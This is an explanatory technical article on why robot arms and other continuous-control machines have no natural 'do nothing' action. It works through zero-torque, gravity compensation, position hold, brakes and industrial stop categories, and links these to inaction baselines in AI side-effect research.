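# Why continuous-control robots have no obvious action that does nothing

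## What "doing nothing" means for a machine

A null action, or no-op, is an action that a designer intends to count as doing nothing. Programs that play games usually have one. In Go, a player may pass instead of placing a stone. Researchers also train and test programs on old Atari video games, for which the Farama Foundation's *Atari* documentation lists NOOP as action 0.

A robot arm has no ready-made action for doing nothing. Its motors take numerical commands, as often as a thousand times a second, and someone who wants the arm to do nothing has to decide which numbers to send, or whether to send any. Letting the motors go slack is a poor way to do nothing because the arm falls. To hold the arm in place, the motors have to keep working, and they usually need a steady stream of commands.

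Engineers need to know which physical behaviour counts as "doing nothing" when they design a way to stop a machine. AI safety researchers face the same question when they compare the state of the world after an AI agent has acted with an inaction baseline, meaning what would have happened had the agent done nothing.

### Control loops, policies and action spaces

A robot runs on a control loop, a cycle of measuring, computing and commanding that repeats for as long as the robot works. The research arm made by the company Franka runs this loop a thousand times a second. In each cycle, sensors measure the angles and speeds of the arm's joints and the forces acting on them, and a program on an outside computer works out a response and sends it to the arm. The program has less than about 300 microseconds to work out each response.

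In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, the situation at a given moment is called the state, and what the agent sends in response is called its action. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into its next action. In recent robots, the policy is often a trained neural network. The action space is the set of all valid actions, and OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* divides action spaces into two kinds. Go and Atari have discrete action spaces, with a finite number of moves to choose from. A robot in the physical world has a continuous action space, in which every action is a set of real numbers. Continuous control means sending such actions many times a second.

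A discrete list of actions contains a null action only if the game's designer put one there, and the designer also decides what it does. A continuous action space always includes an action in which every number is zero. The effect of that action depends on what the numbers stand for, even though it looks like the natural candidate for doing nothing.

The numbers a policy outputs often stand for joint torques. A joint torque is the turning force, in newton metres, that an actuator (the motor or other device that moves a joint) applies at that joint. According to *A Comparison of Action Spaces for Learning Manipulation Tasks* (2019), mapping actions directly to joint torques is the most common arrangement for simulated robots in reinforcement learning. One criticism is that the learned policy must then counteract gravity by itself, so the researchers added a second controller that supplies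 the torque needed to carry the arm's weight. With this controller, a policy that outputs zeros leaves the arm floating instead of dropping it.

Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview* lists joint torques, joint positions and joint velocities among the quantities that a program can command on the same arm. Commanding zero velocity keeps the arm still, but commanding zero position moves every joint to the angle that its sensor reads as zero, which may be far from where the arm is now. To keep the arm still under position control, the program has to keep sending the arm's present position, so the right numbers are different in every pose.

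### Five meanings of doing nothing

Saying that a machine is doing nothing can mean any of five things: the agent sends no command, it sends a command of zero, the motors exert no effort, the body does not move, or the world goes on as if the agent were absent.

A machine has to do something even when no command arrives, and its makers have to choose what. When a command packet goes missing on the Franka arm, the arm's own control computer assumes that the acceleration or the torque stays constant, so the arm carries on as before for a few milliseconds. If packets are missing for 20 cycles in a row, the robot halts for safety reasons, according to Facebook Research's *Troubleshooting* page for users of the arm.

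A robot processes a command of zero like any other command. Franka's manual includes an example program that commands zero torque at every joint, with a note that the robot compensates for gravity. The arm's control computer takes whatever torque the user commands and adds enough to support the arm's weight and cancel friction in the motors. The motors therefore still produce torque when the program commands zero.

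"Doing nothing" can mean that the motors exert no effort or that the body does not move. Both are physical states of the machine, whatever command the program has sent. A table-top toy stays still when its motors exert no effort. When gravity, a spring or its own momentum is pulling on a machine, its motors usually have to work to keep it still, unless a brake or a support takes the load.

The fifth meaning concerns everything outside the machine. A robot that has stopped in a doorway is doing nothing in the other four senses, but it still blocks the door. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) note that research on side effects has used two definitions of inaction. Armstrong and Levinstein defined it in 2017 as the agent never having been deployed, whereas later researchers took it to mean that the agent is present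 and does nothing. The results can differ because an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings.

### A lift between floors

An ordinary passenger lift shows how these meanings differ. The car hangs on steel ropes that run over a grooved wheel at the top of the shaft and down to a counterweight. A motor turns the wheel and a brake clamps it. According to Barkand's *Elevator Safety*, the counterweight weighs as much as the car plus about 45% of its rated load, and about 90% of trips carry a smaller load than that. So on most trips the counterweight is heavier, and the car will run upwards if nothing holds it. Electric power normally holds the brake open and springs close it, so cutting the power closes the brake.

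Suppose the car is standing still between two floors. If the brake is on, the motor can be off. If the brake is open, the motor must keep pushing back against the counterweight with exactly the right force to hold the car in place. A passenger could not tell whether the brake or the motor was holding the car.

A command of zero does not guarantee stillness either. Elevator World's *Elevator Ride Quality Adjustment With A VFD* describes a recording from a lift at the start of a trip. The brake lifted before the motor had enough torque to hold the car, and the motor began to turn before it was commanded to move. Passengers can feel this as a bump.

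In a worse case, on 8 April 2018, a lift at Waterside Plaza in Hong Kong was carrying two passengers from the 7th floor to the 15th, but its doors did not open there. The car kept rising past the 46th, the top floor, and hit the ceiling of the shaft, seriously injuring both passengers. The Electrical and Mechanical Services Department's *Technical Investigation Report on Lift Incident at Waterside Plaza* (2018) concluded that the motor had probably stopped at the 15th floor as it should. However, metal debris from a broken ring had jammed the brake, and the counterweight pulled the car up. The car moved because the motor was doing nothing. Barkand counts at least 18 documented cases in five years of rising lifts that struck the top of the shaft.

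A machine that stays still can affect people in ways that an absent machine would not. When the power failed across Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, emergency workers in the Madrid region carried out 286 operations to free people from lifts, according to NDTV's *286 Rescue Ops Carried Out From Madrid Elevators During Blackout In Spain* (2025). A lift without power sends no commands, its motor applies no force and its brake holds the car in place. Yet these motionless lifts trapped people who would have been on the stairs if the buildings had no lifts.

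In a turn-based game these distinctions nearly vanish. When a Go program passes, it places no stone, the board stays the same, and the program has no weight to hold up in the meantime. But passing still gives the opponent the turn, two passes in a row normally end the game, and a program that sends no move at all will lose on time if there is a clock.

The gap is wider in a video game that keeps running while the player waits. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) describes how Mnih and colleagues, in their 2015 work on Atari, began each game with a random number of no-ops, up to 30. Atari games are deterministic, so otherwise every game would have started the same way. The random wait works only because the game continues during a no-op, so waiting 5 steps leads to a different starting position than waiting 25. But as in the board game, the list of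 actions always includes a null action, and everyone agrees which one it is.

### Why anyone needs a null action

The oldest reason to define "doing nothing" for a machine is to stop it safely. When a modern lift runs too fast, its control system disconnects the motor and applies the brake. Industrial robots have several kinds of emergency stop, which differ in whether and when they cut the power. Each of these designs picks one physical behaviour for when the controller is no longer trusted.

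A policy also needs a way to wait. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested six vision-language-action policies, which are neural networks that map camera images and a written instruction to robot motion commands. When the instruction was left empty, all six moved the simulated robot in every trial. This is unsurprising, because training usually pairs every input with a demonstrated movement, and some developers also delete the moments when the demonstrating robot stood still. As a result, the network gets no examples of holding back.

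One remedy is to separate the decision to act from the movement policy. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) describes an agent whose movement policy produced an action at every step, while a small separate network chose whether to pass that action to the environment ("op") or withhold it ("no-op"). This determines when to withhold a command but not what the body does in the meantime, which is the harder half of the problem on a physical arm.

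A third use is to work out what an agent has caused. In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) simulated 168 agents that each chose one night a week to visit a bar, which was best when neither empty nor crowded. They scored each agent by the difference between the group's result and the result with that agent's choice replaced by a row of zeros, as though the agent had never existed. Agents that learned from this difference converged faster than agents that learned from the group's result alone, by a factor of five in one version of the problem and more than 30 in another.

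No agent could choose the row of zeros, since every agent had to pick a night. Wolpert and his co-authors call the replacement purely fictional and count this as a strength, because nobody has to work out how events would have unfolded without the agent. Skipping that step does little harm in the bar problem, where the agents affect one another only slightly. But a robot that has moved a glass to the edge of a table has changed what happens next, and we can't say what it caused without asking how the room would have developed otherwise.

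Many methods for penalising side effects subtract reward from an agent in proportion to how far the world has departed from an inaction baseline, meaning what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) assume a special no-op with the same effect as the agent "being turned off" for one time step. This assumption is harmless in the small grid worlds they used in their experiments. But a robot arm in mid-air will fall if it is turned off for long enough, unless a brake catches it.

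A baseline can also be used to measure performance without imposing a penalty. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) reviews several such baselines. One, which Kosoy proposed in 2021 for agents that may hand any decision to a human, is the expected result of handing over every decision.

### Five tests for a null action

These uses have different requirements. An emergency stop has to work when the controller has failed, and it may ruin the workpiece. An inaction baseline may exist only in a calculation, but it is useless if the "inactive" agent wrecks the room. The same five questions therefore apply to arms, legged robots, vehicles and people.

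Ways of doing nothing differ in whether they are always available. A Go player can pass on any turn, and a lift can clamp its brake anywhere in the shaft, but the lift can wait with its doors open only when it is at a floor.

Some ways of keeping a lift car still depend on working control. Holding the car with the motor requires power, sensors and a functioning program. The spring brake requires none of these, but its plunger must slide freely, as the Hong Kong accident showed. Barkand also describes an extra brake that uses compressed air to grip the ropes. It engages automatically when the control power fails, but only if there is air in the tank, so another device has to monitor the pressure.

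One test of whether a machine is doing nothing is whether it leaves the world as it would be without the machine. A machine can fail this test without moving, as the case of the stranded passengers in Madrid shows.

Lindner and colleagues point out that taking no action is often safe for a cleaning robot but would probably cause a crash if an agent were driving a car on a highway. They say that designing safe baselines for continuous control is an open problem that researchers must solve before they can use side-effect penalties on such tasks.

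A default action is also hard to specify without knowing the task. "Pull over and stop" is a sensible default for a car but doesn't apply to a surgical robot. Lindner and colleagues consider having experts write a safe default policy for each application, but warn that this takes time and is not always feasible. It also makes the default depend on knowledge of the task, when the default was supposed to be neutral. Kosoy's rule of always handing over to a human avoids this because it can be stated the same way for any task. However, it works only where a human is present and quick enough to take over, and what happens next is then the human's action.

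## A robot arm held up against gravity

A robot arm at rest stays at rest only if the torques at each joint cancel out. The torque from gravity changes with the arm's pose, so the motor torque that holds the arm still must change too. A single link turning on a single joint is enough to show this and to compare the possible ways of doing nothing.

### The equation of motion

Lynch and Park (2017), in *Modern Robotics*, describe the motion of an arm with any number of joints in one equation. For an arm that isn't touching anything, and with slightly simpler symbols than theirs, it reads:

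M(θ)α + c(θ, ω) + b(ω) + g(θ) = τ

Here θ stands for the joint angles, ω for the joint speeds, and α for the joint accelerations. Every term is a torque, and the terms on the left add up to τ, the torque from the motors.

- M(θ)α is the inertia term, the torque it takes to speed the arm up or slow it down. It depends on the pose because a stretched-out arm is harder to swing than a folded one.
- c(θ, ω) covers the effects that moving joints have on one another. A swinging forearm, for example, tugs at the shoulder.
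- b(ω) is friction. In the simplest model it grows in proportion to speed. Real joints also have static friction, which resists a joint that is about to start moving.
- g(θ) is the torque it takes to carry the arm's weight in its present pose.

If the hand presses on a table or a wall, the equation gains another term for the contact force.

When the arm is still, its speeds and accelerations are zero. If we ignore static friction, the first three terms are then zero and the equation reduces to g(θ) = τ. To keep the arm still, the motors must produce the torque that balances gravity in that pose, and this torque is zero only in special cases. UPC's *Dynamics Lagrange Formulation* rearranges the equation to give the accelerations produced by given torques. For a single joint at rest with no motor torque, the acceleration is the gravity torque divided by the inertia.

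A uniform link, 1 m long with a mass of 5 kg, is hinged at a joint at one end and points out horizontally. Its centre of mass is 0.5 m from the joint, so the gravity torque is 5 × 9.81 × 0.5 = 24.5 N·m. A 2.5 kg bag hanging from the end of a weightless pole of the same length would produce the same torque. The link's inertia about the joint is ⅓ × 5 × 1² = 1.67 kg·m².

At other angles the gravity torque is 24.5 cos θ, where θ is the angle from the horizontal. It falls to half its horizontal value at 60 degrees and to zero when the link points straight up or down.

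### Five ways for the link to do nothing

An engineer could reasonably say the link is "doing nothing" in any of five cases. They differ in what a sensor has to measure, what a program has to compute and what needs power. The last column gives the link's position half a second after it starts from rest while horizontal, ignoring friction.

| Behaviour | Sensed | Computed | Powered | Link after half a second |
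|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero torque | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Swinging through the lowest point |
| Gravity compensation | Joint angle | Gravity torque, from a model of the arm | Sensor, computer, motor | Horizontal, if the model is right |
| Position hold | Joint angle and speed | Torque towards the set position | Sensor, computer, motor | 2.8 degrees below horizontal |
| Damping mode | Joint speed | Torque against the motion | Sensor, computer, motor | About 13 degrees below horizontal |
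| Holding brake | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing while it holds | Horizontal |

At zero torque, the link starts to turn at 24.5 / 1.67 = 14.7 rad/s². The tip drops about 7 cm in the first tenth of a second, faster than a dropped ball, because the link turns about the joint as one rigid piece. It reaches the bottom after about half a second, with the tip moving at 5.4 m/s, and then swings up the other side. The arm could hit someone standing under it, so applying zero torque does not count as inaction.

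Gravity compensation is motor torque that a program computes to cancel the arm's weight. A sensor measures the joint angle, the program calculates 24.5 cos θ, and the motor supplies that torque. Someone can then push the link to a new angle by hand, and it will stay there once friction has stopped it, because the program has no set position to return it to.

Gravity compensation works only as well as the program's model of the arm. Suppose the link picks up a 1 kg load at its tip that the model doesn't include. The load adds 9.8 N·m of gravity torque and raises the inertia to 2.67 kg·m², so the link sinks at about 3.7 rad/s² and is 26 degrees lower after half a second. Errors in the model of the arm itself have the same effect. Lynch and Park simulate a controller whose model puts the centre of mass 20% too close to the joint. That error would leave 4.9 N·m of this link's gravity torque uncompensated,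 and the link would start to sink at 2.9 rad/s².

The software for the Franka arm lets users enter the mass of a payload so that the arm can compensate for it. But if the program is compensating for a 1 kg object and the object slips out of the gripper, the motor produces 9.8 N·m too much torque, and the empty link accelerates upwards at 5.9 rad/s².

Position hold is active control that pushes a joint back whenever it leaves its set position. It usually combines a virtual spring, whose torque grows with the distance from the set position, and a virtual damper, whose torque opposes the joint's motion. With a spring stiffness of 500 N·m/rad, each degree of error produces about 8.7 N·m of torque.

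A spring produces no torque until something stretches it, so the link has to sag before the motor carries any weight. The link comes to rest where the spring torque equals the gravity torque, here about 2.8 degrees (0.049 radians) below the set position, which leaves the tip 5 cm too low. Lynch and Park simulate a lighter link with a very soft spring (2.2 N·m/rad), and it settles about 23 degrees below its target.

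A stiffer spring would reduce the sag, to 0.3 degrees at 4,500 N·m/rad. But Lynch and Park warn that high stiffness can make the torque change in rapid jerks and set flexible parts vibrating. They add that the joint may become unstable because the control loop runs only a limited number of times a second. An integral term can also reduce the sag, by adding up the error over time and increasing the torque until the error is gone. In their simulation it removes the sag but makes the link overshoot first. Many robot controllers omit it to preserve stability.

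Adding gravity compensation to the spring also removes the sag, and the combination holds the link up better under an unexpected load than gravity compensation alone. The unexpected 1 kg load lowers the link by 1.1 degrees, and the link stops there. But the spring also resists people, so moving the tip 10 cm by hand takes about 50 newtons, and the link springs back when the person lets go.

In damping mode, the motor resists the link's motion in proportion to its speed and has no target position. With damping of 50 N·m·s/rad, the link speeds up until the damping torque equals the gravity torque, at 24.5 / 50 = 0.49 rad/s, or about 28 degrees a second. It gets close to this speed within a tenth of a second, then slows down because gravity exerts less torque on the link as it swings down. It takes about 2.7 seconds to swing down 60 degrees. Damping mode therefore makes the arm descend slowly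 instead of falling, and the program needs no model of the arm's weight. But it can't hold the arm up, because the damping torque is zero whenever the link stops.

A holding brake clamps the joint mechanically when the power goes off, as the spring brake of a lift does. It only has to withstand the 24.5 N·m of gravity torque plus the torque from whatever the arm is carrying. It needs no sensor or program, so a wrong model or an unexpected load makes no difference unless the brake slips. But if the motor cuts out a tenth of a second before the brake grips, the link drops the same 7 cm as at zero torque, and the brake then has to stop a moving link. The brake also prevents anyone from pushing the arm out of the way until it releases.

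### Why holding still uses electricity

In mechanics, a motor's work is its torque multiplied by the angle it turns through. A motor that holds the link stationary turns through no angle, so it does no mechanical work. A shelf also holds a book up against gravity, and it needs no power supply.

The motor needs electricity because its torque comes from current in its windings. Lynch and Park note that, for a direct-current motor without gears, controlling the current is enough to control the torque. The windings have electrical resistance, so the current heats them whether or not the motor turns.

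For example, suppose the motor produces 0.1 N·m per ampere, has a winding resistance of 1 ohm, and drives the joint through a gear that multiplies torque by 100. Holding the link takes 0.245 N·m at the motor, which requires 2.45 amperes and produces about 6 watts of heat. The extra 1 kg at the tip raises the torque by 40% and nearly doubles the heat, to 12 watts, because heat grows with the square of the current.

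Gravity compensation and position hold use almost the same power while the link is at rest, because both have to produce about 24.5 N·m. Measuring the motor current would not distinguish them until somebody pushed the link.

Engineers often measure a controller's effort by squaring the torque and adding up the squares over time, as Lynch and Park do when they compare controllers. By this measure, letting the arm fall takes no effort, whereas holding it up takes more with every second. A designer who rewards a learning agent for low effort therefore gives it some reason to drop the arm.

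### When zero torque is harmless

Some arms stay in place when their motors produce no torque. One reason is friction in the gears. A gear that multiplies the motor's torque by 100 also multiplies the effect of motor-side friction at the joint by 100. Static friction of 0.25 N·m at the motor shaft becomes 25 N·m at the joint, which is just enough to hold the example link, but not enough to hold it with a 1 kg load.

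This friction makes the torque at the joint hard to control, so some arms measure the joint torque directly and others use software to cancel part of the friction. An arm that friction would have held in place may drift once the software starts to cancel that friction.

A counterweight can balance the link at every angle. A 10 kg mass fixed 25 cm behind the joint produces a gravity torque equal and opposite to that of the 5 kg link in front of it, and both torques shrink together as the link tilts. But changing the load upsets the balance. If the link picks up 1 kg at its tip, it starts to sink at about 3 rad/s².

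Gravity has no effect on a link that turns about a vertical axis, or on a machine axis that slides horizontally, because the motion is horizontal. The g(θ) term is therefore zero, and zero torque leaves a resting link at rest but does not stop a moving one. Lynch and Park point out that without friction, a link turning about a vertical axis would keep turning forever. With the friction they assume in their example, it would take about 3.5 seconds to lose half its speed.

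A link that hangs straight down does not fall when its motor applies no torque. A designer can therefore move the arm to such a pose, or to a rest that supports it, before switching off the motors. This makes zero torque safe at the end of a planned movement, but an agent that has to do nothing in the middle of a task is rarely in the right pose.

### What a command of zero means

A policy sends numbers rather than named commands, and the effect of sending all zeros depends on the software between the policy and the motors. The arm may float, fall, hold still, sink slowly or move to a different pose.

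#### Zero torque

On a real Franka arm, zero torque means floating, and Franka Robotics calls its zero-torque example program "Gravity Compensation".

Universal Robots, another manufacturer, describes a similar command in its manual page *direct_torque*. The command sets the joint torques 500 times a second and always compensates for gravity, so users should leave gravity out of the torques they send. To keep the arm in torque control, the program has to repeat the command at every time step, even if the torques are all zero. If it misses a step, the arm goes back to position control and needs another command to tell it whether to stop or carry on.

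A floating arm doesn't always move smoothly. In a post titled *Inquiry Regarding RTDE Control Interface API for Direct Torque Control*, a student describes using test software to send zero torque to every joint of a Universal Robots UR5e arm, which then vibrated excessively at the slightest touch. Universal Robots has since released the torque command and later revised its friction compensation. By default, the command cancels 70 to 90% of the friction it models, depending on the joint and the type of friction.

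In *Control your robot*, a tutorial for the Genesis World physics simulator, a simulated Franka arm falls under gravity when the program commands zero force. A position target, however, stays in effect until the program replaces it, so the arm stays up even if the program sends nothing more.

Franka's developers ran into this mismatch in the package they maintain for simulating the arm in Gazebo, another simulator. As of September 2026, the package's change log on ROS Index lists a new component that adds the torque needed to counter gravity, so that the zero-torque examples behave as they do on the real robot "instead of collapsing".

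The difference could be dangerous when a policy is moved from one system to another. Suppose a policy learns in a simulator without gravity compensation that 24.5 N·m keeps the example link still. On an arm that adds its own 24.5 N·m, the same command makes the link accelerate upwards at 14.7 rad/s², the same rate at which it would fall with no torque applied. The controller software documented by learnsyslab can add gravity compensation for arms whose interface doesn't already include it, so whoever sets it up has to know which kind of arm they have.

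#### Zero velocity

A simple velocity controller can let a joint drift when the commanded velocity is zero, because it keeps no record of where the joint was. robosuite's *Composite Controllers*, part of the manual for a robot simulation toolkit, gives the rule as a torque proportional to the difference between the desired speed and the actual speed. When the desired speed is zero, this torque is pure damping. Without gravity compensation, the example link would sink at 0.49 rad/s under a zero-velocity command.

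*Motion Generators*, from the manual of another simulator, Isaac Orbit, warns that velocity control often needs gravity compensation and suggests switching gravity off for the simulated arm. With compensation, zero velocity keeps the link still, but the link won't return to its old position after a push. The Franka arm's built-in joint controller follows a desired position as well as a desired speed, so zero velocity amounts to a position hold on that arm.

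#### Zero position

When actions are absolute joint positions, an action of zero commands the joint to move to its zero position. If the example link hangs straight down and its zero position is horizontal, the virtual spring pulls with 500 × 1.57 = 785 N·m, about 32 times the torque that would hold the link up. A real motor would reach its limit well below that. Genesis World's tutorial, for example, caps the four strongest joints at 87 N·m.

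Franka guards against sudden jumps in commanded position. A program must start from the last position sent to the arm, and the control computer calculates speed by dividing the change between two commands by a thousandth of a second. A jump of one radian would count as 1,000 rad/s and trigger an error.

An arm may move even without a command. In the simulator SAPIEN, every joint starts with a target position of zero, so if a programmer switches on position control without setting a target, the arm moves towards its zero pose.

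#### Zero change of pose

Many learned policies command a change of pose, such as "move the hand 1 cm to the left". The effect of a zero command depends on what the change is relative to, so zero doesn't necessarily mean "stay". In the manual for ManiSkill, a simulator for training robot policies, *Controllers / Action Spaces* describes two versions. One adds the change to the joint's measured position, and the other adds it to the previous target. robosuite offers the same choice for the position of the hand.

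The two versions behave differently when something pulls on the arm. Suppose the example link is under position hold at 500 N·m/rad, with no gravity compensation and just enough damping to prevent bouncing, and a policy sends "zero change" 20 times a second. If the change is relative to the previous target, the target stays fixed and the link rests 2.8 degrees below it. If the change is relative to the measured position, the link sags a little, the next command makes that lower position the new target, and the link sags again. Repeated "zero change" commands therefore let the link creep downwards at about 20 degrees a second.

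This creep is easy to miss in simulation. ManiSkill recommends disabling gravity for the robot because computing the compensation is slow, and an arm without weight doesn't creep. But an object in its gripper still has weight, so the arm can start to creep when it picks something up.

Which version is better depends on the purpose. If a person pushes the arm aside, measuring from the current position lets it stay where the person put it, while measuring from the old target makes it spring back.

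#### The middle of a range

Software for training policies often rescales every action to a range from −1 to 1, with zero in the middle. According to the controller table in the DexSuite manual, the software multiplies velocity and torque actions by the largest allowed value, so zero stays zero. For joint position, it maps −1 and 1 to the two ends of the joint's travel. If the example link can turn from 30 degrees below the horizontal to 120 degrees above it, an action of zero sends it to the midpoint, 45 degrees above the horizontal.

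Changes of pose can have the same problem if the limits are uneven. By default, robosuite maps −1 and 1 to movements of 5 cm in opposite directions, so zero means no movement. But a cautious designer might let the hand rise by 5 cm per step and sink by only 2 cm. Zero would then mean a rise of 1.5 cm, the midpoint between those limits. At 20 steps a second, the hand would climb at 30 cm a second.

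#### The gripper

A gripper command is often binary, open or closed, with no value that means "leave it alone". The file *libero_utils.py*, from software for testing vision-language-action policies in simulation, defines a no-op action for letting the simulation run "while the robot does nothing". The action is six zeros for the arm's movement followed by −1, the command to open the gripper.

That is fine at the start of a test, when the gripper is empty. If the robot is holding a cup, the same no-op drops it. Changing the −1 to a 1 would keep hold of the cup, but would close an empty gripper on anything between its fingers. The right value depends on what the gripper was doing a moment earlier, so no fixed row of numbers can serve as a null action for the whole robot.

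A layer of software above the motor commands can solve this by storing the earlier state. PyTorch's *MuJoCo scripted manipulation with human-readable robot actions* gives a simulated arm a list of named actions, including "wait". The software translates "wait" into a long series of low-level commands that hold the arm at its current joint target. The gripper can similarly be set to "open", "closed" or "keep". "Wait" is something like a pass in Go, but only because the low-level commands keep holding the arm in position.

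## Emergency stops on industrial robots

A "wait" command depends on working software, so it is no use as an emergency stop. Robot makers have to decide in advance what the arm will do when that software may have failed. International standards define three kinds of stop they can choose from.

### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

The three categories come from IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* gives these definitions:

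- Stop category 0 cuts the power to the actuators at once. It counts as an uncontrolled stop, because the motors can no longer steer the machine while it comes to rest.
- Stop category 1 is a controlled stop. The motors keep their power while they bring the machine to rest, and then the power goes off.
- Stop category 2 is also a controlled stop, but the power stays on afterwards.

A stop category describes how a machine stops, whatever the reason. A person triggers an emergency stop deliberately with a single action, usually by pressing a red button. A protective stop usually starts automatically, for example when someone walks through a light curtain, a row of beams that guards the robot's work area. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* calls it a common misconception that "emergency stop" and "stop category" mean the same thing.

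### One arm under each kind of stop

The link from the earlier example, 1 m long with a mass of 5 kg, is rotating downward through the horizontal at 1 rad/s when the stop signal arrives, so its tip is moving at 1 m/s. Suppose the brake takes 0.05 seconds to close after the power goes off and then resists with 60 N·m. Suppose the motor can stop the link in 0.2 seconds if it still has power, and a category 1 stop cuts the power after 0.5 seconds.

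| Time after the signal | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Power goes off and the link speeds up | Motor starts to slow the link | Motor starts to slow the link |
| 0.05 s | Brake closes on a link moving at 1.7 rad/s | Link still slowing | Link still slowing |
| 0.13 s | Link stops, 8.0 degrees lower | Link still slowing | Link still slowing |
| 0.2 s | Brake holds | Link stops, 5.7 degrees lower, and the motor holds it | Link stops, 5.7 degrees lower, and the motor holds it |
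| 0.5 s | Brake holds | Power goes off and the link starts to sink | Motor holds |
| 0.59 s | Brake holds | Brake has stopped the link, 7.5 degrees lower | Motor holds |

In the category 0 stop, the link speeds up by more than 70% before the brake touches it. It travels further than in the other two stops but comes to rest sooner. If the link had been rising at the same speed, gravity would have helped to stop it in about 0.06 seconds, after it had turned less than 2 degrees. So the same stop can have quite different effects depending on how the arm was moving.

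The category 1 stop has a second, smaller drop when the motor loses power before the brake engages. A designer can avoid this by engaging the brake before cutting the power.

Real robots follow the same pattern. *Overview of robot stopping functions*, from a manual for ABB robots, describes a category 0 stop, in which the power goes off and the brakes close. The motors also help slow the arm by acting as generators, turning some of its motion into electricity. This stops the arm in the shortest time and distance, but it heavily stresses the mechanics and the arm leaves its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the motors stay powered for about one second and bring the arm to rest on or very close to the path. Then the power goes off and the brakes close.

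During a category 1 stop, the Meca500, a small arm that weighs less than 5 kg, spends more time holding still than slowing down. According to *Safety*, part of the manual from its maker, Mecademic, the main joints stop from full speed within 0.10 to 0.13 seconds, after turning 6 to 8 degrees. The power goes off 0.45 seconds after the signal, so the motors hold the stopped arm in place for about 0.3 seconds.

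Drives, the electronics that feed current to the motors, don't all close the brake at the same point in a stop. Rockwell Automation's *Stopping Sequences* describes a category 0 stop in which the drive cuts the motor's current, then closes the brake once the motor has stopped turning or a time limit has passed. This reduces wear on the brake when the load is a spinning drum. But the example link would fall until the brake closed, so the time limit would have to be very short.

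### Safety functions in the motor drive

Another standard, IEC 61800-5-2, defines safety functions that manufacturers can build into a drive. Control Design's article explains how four of them relate to the stop categories.

Safe torque off (STO), which corresponds to category 0, blocks the current that produces torque. The drive stays switched on, so it can restart faster than if a switch had disconnected it from the mains. Safe stop 1 (SS1), which corresponds to category 1, slows the motor and triggers STO after a set delay. Safe stop 2 (SS2), which corresponds to category 2, slows the motor and then starts a safe operating stop (SOS), in which the motor keeps its power while the drive checks that the motor's position stays within a set range.

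In a safe operating stop, ordinary position control holds the arm in place, and a separate safety function checks that it stays still. Robot standards call this combination a monitored standstill.

Safe torque off leaves the arm at zero torque, so an arm that has to stay up also needs a brake. Coleman (2023), in *AKD2G Controlled Stop and Holding Brake Timing*, warns that safe torque off on the AKD2G drive skips the controlled stop and does not control when the brake closes. The brake engages as soon as possible after the power stage turns off, but always with some delay.

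### Why an emergency stop ends with the power off

IEC 60204-1 allows only category 0 or category 1 for an emergency stop, and the designer must choose between them through a risk assessment. According to Control Design, category 2 is ruled out because the machine still has power after it stops and could start again without any further step. After an emergency stop, someone must release the button and then reset the machine before it can restart.

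Another argument against category 2 is that it relies on the ordinary controller to hold the arm still. If someone pressed the button because the arm was moving unpredictably, that controller may be the part that has failed.

Category 1 carries the same risk, but only until a fixed delay ends and the power goes off. If the Meca500 does not detect the stop signal, its joints can keep turning at full speed for the whole delay of 0.45 seconds. Mecademic calculates that they would turn 67 to 81 degrees, about ten times as far as in a normal stop, and that the brakes would then permanently damage the robot. In that time, the arm could still hit a person standing close by.

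Category 0 avoids this risk, but it can be more dangerous for other reasons. Control Design gives the example of a large drum or a fast flywheel, which may keep spinning for a long time after its motor loses power, so it is safer to stop it under power and then cut the power. For an arm that could fall on someone, the safer choice depends on how quickly the brakes close and how well they grip. The risk assessment therefore has to weigh the danger from the machine's momentum and weight without control against the danger from a faulty controller with another half second of power.

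### Why protective stops keep the power on

Suppose a worker reaches into a robot's work area every two minutes to load a part. The robot then has to stop 240 times in an eight-hour shift, usually when nothing has gone wrong. If every stop cut the power, the brakes would have to close each time, and the arm might sag a little.

A category 2 stop avoids this. Mecademic's *User Manual* (2020) explains that the motors then hold all six joints of the Meca500 in place, so the brakes stay open and gravity causes no further movement. In a category 1 stop, the three wrist joints can move freely because only the first three joints have brakes. The tool may then sink slowly, and Mecademic warns that this could injure someone, depending on the tool.

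A category 2 stop is only as reliable as the equipment that keeps the robot still. Mecademic's current manual describes a "software stop" that prevents movement while the motors keep their power, and warns that users must not treat it as a protective stop because it is not safety-rated. Its configuration command, SetPStop2Cfg, suggests that it is a later version of the category 2 protective stop in the 2020 manual. An arm in a software stop looks the same as one in a safety-rated category 2 stop, but only the safety-rated stop relies on parts that have been shown to hold the arm still, or check that it is still, reliably enough to protect a person.

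### How Universal Robots combines the stops

Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* shows how one manufacturer uses all three categories on the same arm.

Pressing the emergency stop button triggers a category 1 stop. The controller commands every joint to stop, and the motors lose power once the safety system has confirmed that all the joints are at a standstill. The tool's electrical connections also lose power, so a gripper that a spring closes when the power goes off would keep hold of an object, but an electromagnetic gripper would drop it.

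A light curtain or similar device triggers what Universal Robots calls a safeguard stop, which is category 2. The arm stops along its planned path, the motors keep their power, and the tool's connections are unaffected. The robot can therefore keep holding a part while a person is in the work area and then continue from the same place.

The term "protective stop" can cause confusion. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* explains that the ISO robot standards use it for the safeguard stop, whereas the company uses it for stops unrelated to safety.

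A detected fault leads to a different result from pressing the emergency stop button. Universal Robots defines the robot's safe state, the condition it should enter when something goes wrong, as a category 0 or 1 stop with drive power removed. Exceeding a joint's built-in torque limit causes a category 0 stop. So does a cut wire in the emergency stop circuit, according to Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*. This makes sense if the aim is to rely on as few parts as possible. When a person presses the button, the controller is probably still working and can stop the arm gently, but a fault in the safety system gives less reason to trust the controller.

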